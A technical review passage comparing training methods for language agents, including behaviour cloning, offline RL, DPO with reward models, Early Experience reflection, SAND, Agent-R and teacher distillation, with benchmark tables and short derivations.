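The researchers tested both methods on simulated robots, with equal amounts of data. The table gives success rates in percent. The noisy data include failed attempts.

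| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Offline reinforcement learning needed careful tuning to get these results on expert data, and without tuning it did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. With human demonstrations of a robot hand, the methods' results were much closer, and cloning had the higher average at opening a door. In small grid mazes with perfect data, cloning did best. The largest gains in the table came from noisy data, which, unlike more demonstrations by the same careful expert, show what happens when the robot leaves the expert's path.

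### Errors over long tasks

Another objection to cloning is that its errors compound. Ross and colleagues' bound allows the agent's loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic for the usual SFT loss. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the clone's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

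$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of expert runs, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and *R* is the largest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, *R* is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* grows with the length of the task, but the shortfall then grows linearly instead of quadratically.

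The proof counts runs that contain a disagreement, not mistaken steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, both produce the same run, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a disagreement loses at most *R*. Training also rules out policies that disagree often. If a policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in 40% of runs, the chance that none of 20 expert runs contains a disagreement is 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 27,000. That chance is the same whether the runs have five steps or 500.

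Ross and colleagues' bound starts from the average error per step. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could mean that 1% of runs go wrong at every step, or that up to half of all runs contain a mistake. The bound has to hold even when half of all runs contain a mistake.

Foster and colleagues cloned agents for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clones' shortfall relative to the original agents did not grow with the length of the task. A simplified test of text generation gave broadly similar results.

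The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy and that the number of policies does not grow with the number of steps. The second assumption is plausible for language agents because they use the same parameters at every step. But a small model may be unable to reproduce the choices of a much larger one it imitates. This may be one reason Lauffer and colleagues' software agents drifted away from the stronger model they had copied. Too few runs could also explain the drift, and the bound is little help in estimating how many would be enough, since |Π| is enormous for a language model.

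If the expert's choices vary, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. The size of this slower term depends on how much the choices differ in value, so arbitrary variation between nearly equal actions does little harm. An even split between A and B has a variance in action value of 0.0006, compared with 0.0625 for an even split between A and D, which is about a hundred times as much.

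More data of the same kind may add little. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, trained clones on random subsets of recordings of simulated moving robots. Clones trained on 1% to 5% of the data typically reached 90% of the performance achieved with all of it, whereas image classifiers needed about 20% of their data. When weaker policies had chosen the states and a strong policy had only labelled them, a lower loss often did not improve performance, because much of the loss came from states that a good policy seldom visits. These robots are much simpler than language agents, but the result is a reason to choose new states carefully before collecting more of the old ones.

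### Why judging can be easier than acting

Preference training often outperforms SFT, but the reason is not obvious. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that once people have labelled a set of pairs, no later computation can add information about their preferences. A reward model can at most preserve the information in those labels, and using it to label new samples adds no new human judgements.

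Under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it provably gives the same result as DPO on the original pairs. This requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. One method of contrasting demonstrations with the model's own samples also provably has the same average update as SFT, much like Chen and Yuille's result for the first step of DPO.

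In practice the two routes perform differently. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and settings in both arms. In one arm, they ran DPO on the original pairs. In the other, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the current policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The second arm's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every amount of data they tried.

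Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to score the finished text, while DPO has to express the same judgement through the probability of each token, which must already reflect what could follow. When the researchers made the reward model score text token by token, its accuracy on new pairs fell. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests the judgement is fairly simple.

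Two further experiments made judging a summary about as hard as writing one. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and new samples scored by the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was the word overlap with a human reference summary, and new samples brought no gain. To predict that score, a judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. Very short summaries may also leave less room for improvement. In the second experiment, the model still had room to improve, since another pass of ordinary DPO raised its score slightly.

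Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap for agents, whose tasks require more planning, but they didn't test this. The prediction fits Xiong and colleagues' search agents, which did better with a process reward model than with DPO, although the reward model had extra samples to choose from. The gap should shrink when an agent only picks a short command from a list, as in ALFWorld, and it may disappear when nobody can judge an action without finishing the task.

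This account only partly supports supervised training. Both arms used DPO, so the difference between them can't come from the loss. Developers could use the same reward model to pick the agent's best new actions and then train on those with SFT, which doesn't need rejected actions, but the reward model would still have learned from comparisons. The argument about information also starts from pairs that have already been collected, so it doesn't show that developers can discard the rejected actions without losing anything.

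### Writing the alternatives into the target

An agent can also learn about alternatives through SFT if they appear in the training text. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert runs. At each state, the untrained agent proposes several other actions, and the environment executes them. The training data come from what happens after each action, so no reward is needed.

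In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the next state *s*′ after each alternative action, and then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The first stage minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

An agent booking a flight might learn that an invalid date leads to an error message. This loss does not mark the action as bad, so the agent itself has to connect the error message with failure.

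In *self-reflection*, the model reads the results of the expert's action and an alternative, then writes an explanation *c* of why the expert's action is better. Training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c, a^+ \mid s)$$

In the Mother Love Bone example, the explanation might read, "I could answer Green River, but nothing I have found supports it, so I should search for Wood's earlier bands." The update is still ordinary SFT, but the target now includes the rejected answer and the reason for rejecting it.

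The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The search column is an F1 score, and the others are success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Tau-bench | Travel planning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert actions | 80.5 | 47.3 | 54.7 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 41.0 |
| With predicted results | 85.9 | 58.6 | 57.0 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 44.3 |
| With reflections | 85.2 | 58.2 | 68.0 | 41.7 | 32.2 | 41.8 |

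Both methods beat SFT in all eight environments with all three models. Reflection helped most with travel plans and science experiments, where the agent has to satisfy several constraints or plan many steps. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, predicting results raised the 8B model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than on familiar tasks.

These results are also evidence on whether more demonstrations are enough. On WebShop, either method did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than SFT alone did with all of them. On ALFWorld, half was enough to do so. The extra information came from executing the agent's own actions, which is easy in a simulator but can be risky on a live website.

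When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, WebShop success fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO on the same alternatives reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, better than SFT but worse than either new method. These figures come from the best point before DPO training collapsed, which happened within tens of steps. Chen and Yuille's agents also did badly without an SFT term, so a more stable version of DPO might have done better.

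The reflection prompt asks the model to explain why the expert was right, even if the alternative was just as good. In that case, the agent would learn an argument for choosing one of two equally good actions over the other. Zhang and colleagues found that reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per state, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that led to success. The explanations also draw on results that the agent won't have seen when it has to choose, so it may learn to state consequences it hasn't checked.

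*SAND*, by Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), trains an agent to write out a comparison of several candidate actions before it acts. Xia and colleagues worry that agents trained by SFT or on preference pairs commit too readily to actions that only look plausible. They report an average improvement of 20% over their initial SFT agent on two tasks.

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses recovery from mistakes. *Agentic Critical Training* gives an example of failure to recover, in which a behavior-cloned ALFWorld agent fails to put a cloth in a cabinet and then repeats the same command for more than 30 steps.

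Agent-R uses the agent's own runs to build examples of recovering from mistakes. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), it explores many possible runs with a tree search and sorts them into good and bad by their final rewards. The model then picks the point in a bad run where it should change course, and is trained on a corrected version of the run. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) instead compares different models' successes and failures on the same task and turns the differences into written advice. The advice guides the creation of training data, but the finished agent works without it.

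### Supervised reflection against action judgement

*Agentic Critical Training* compares these methods with its own, which first rewards the model for picking the expert's action from a pair and then applies SFT. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Early Experience here means only the reflection method.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
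|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert actions | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Early Experience | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| SAND | 85.7 | 83.1 | 20.3 | 29.4 |
| Agent-R | 87.9 | 81.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Action judgement, then SFT | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |

On ScienceWorld, action judgement scores 3.4 points higher than the next-best method, SAND. Its lead is only 0.5 to 1.9 points on WebShop and both ALFWorld sets. None of the three reflection methods beats SFT on every test set.

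With the second model, Olmo-3-7B, supervised reflection sometimes did much worse than SFT. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, SFT reached 62.6%, while Early Experience reached only 42.6% and SAND 36.9%. Agent-R reached 66.4% and action judgement 74.5%. Olmo's reflections may have been poor because it solved at most 12% of these tasks before training. But Zhang and colleagues' smallest Llama model solved only 8.6% of its ALFWorld tasks before training and still gained from reflection, so a weak starting model can't be the whole explanation.

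All these tests come from the paper that introduced the winning method, and the rival methods had to be reimplemented for them. The reimplemented Agent-R has no tree search. It treats the agent's first departure from the expert's run as the mistake and then continues with the rest of the expert's run, which could teach the agent to correct actions that were fine.

The Early Experience results here are also hard to reconcile with the original ones. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 13.3 points on ScienceWorld for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.9 here. Their SFT agent succeeded on 54.7% of tasks, while the SFT agent here scored only 21.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. The models, data and scoring differ, so neither result refutes the other. In a smaller test with Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, Early Experience matched action judgement on familiar tasks, at 88.6%, but scored three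 points lower on new ones.

SFT on short actions can damage other abilities. After SFT on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 51.5% to 44.6%. After Early Experience training it was 51.9%, probably because the training targets still contained reasoning. SAND also preserved the GPQA score but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 86.9% to 81.0%.

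### Learning from a teacher's full probabilities

Supervised training can cover the alternatives more directly if a stronger model gives a probability for each of them. In distillation on the student's own runs, the student acts, and a teacher model reads the same states. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}\right]$$

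Here π<sub>*T*</sub> is the teacher's policy. The states come from the student's runs, so, as in DAgger, the student gets guidance in the situations it reaches. The teacher gives a probability for every possible action, instead of picking one as DAgger's expert does.

If each action has its own logit, with *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* as the student's and teacher's probabilities, the update to each logit is

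$$p_k\left[\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

The KL term is the negative of the student's average value of log(*q*/*p*). The bracket is therefore an advantage, with the log ratio serving as a step reward.

Suppose the teacher chooses A 55% of the time, B 44%, C (the repeated search) 0.7% and D 0.1%. These are the probabilities under the best policy from the DPO derivation with β = 0.1. The table compares the first updates.

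| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| SFT on actions sampled from the teacher | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Distillation from the full probabilities | +0.45 | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

The last row is exactly ten times the policy-gradient update with the true action values. The teacher's log ratios equal those values divided by β, plus a constant, so they preserve how close B is to A in value and how far behind D is. The student gets this information without preference pairs, a reward model or rollouts.

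Real teachers are less informative because their probabilities show what they would do, which may reflect habits of wording as much as the value of an action. If a teacher strongly prefers the phrasing of action A, distillation will lower the student's probability of choosing action B, even though B is nearly as good. The teacher may also give poor guidance in unusual states that it would never have reached itself.

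For real actions, the teacher scores one token at a time. If the student writes "Andrew Wood singer", the teacher's probabilities compare "Andrew" with "Mother" and "singer" with "bands". They cover every alternative next token but not every complete action, because they don't show how the teacher would have continued after "Mother".

Li and colleagues improved the student with DAgger by labelling the states it visited with single actions. A fair test of whether full probabilities help more would keep those states fixed and compare training on the teacher's chosen action with training on its whole distribution over actions.

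When the teacher's choices vary, training on its full probabilities should take less data than training on its actions alone. If the teacher chooses action A 55% of the time in some state, 100 sampled actions would estimate that figure with a standard error of about five percentage points, while the teacher's probabilities give it directly. Foster and colleagues prove that labelling the states the learner visits brings no general advantage, but their proof doesn't cover this case because their expert returns only actions.

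The method requires more access to the teacher than SFT on recorded runs. Developers must run the teacher on every state the student reaches and read the probabilities it assigns to the student's tokens. This is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. Model APIs often return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and some providers forbid customers from training competing models on the output.

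Developers without a stronger model could use a copy of the student as the teacher and give the copy extra information, such as the right answer. That would bring back the problem of lucky guesses. A copy given the answer "Malfunkshun" might well favor answering at once, and the student would learn to answer before it had any evidence.
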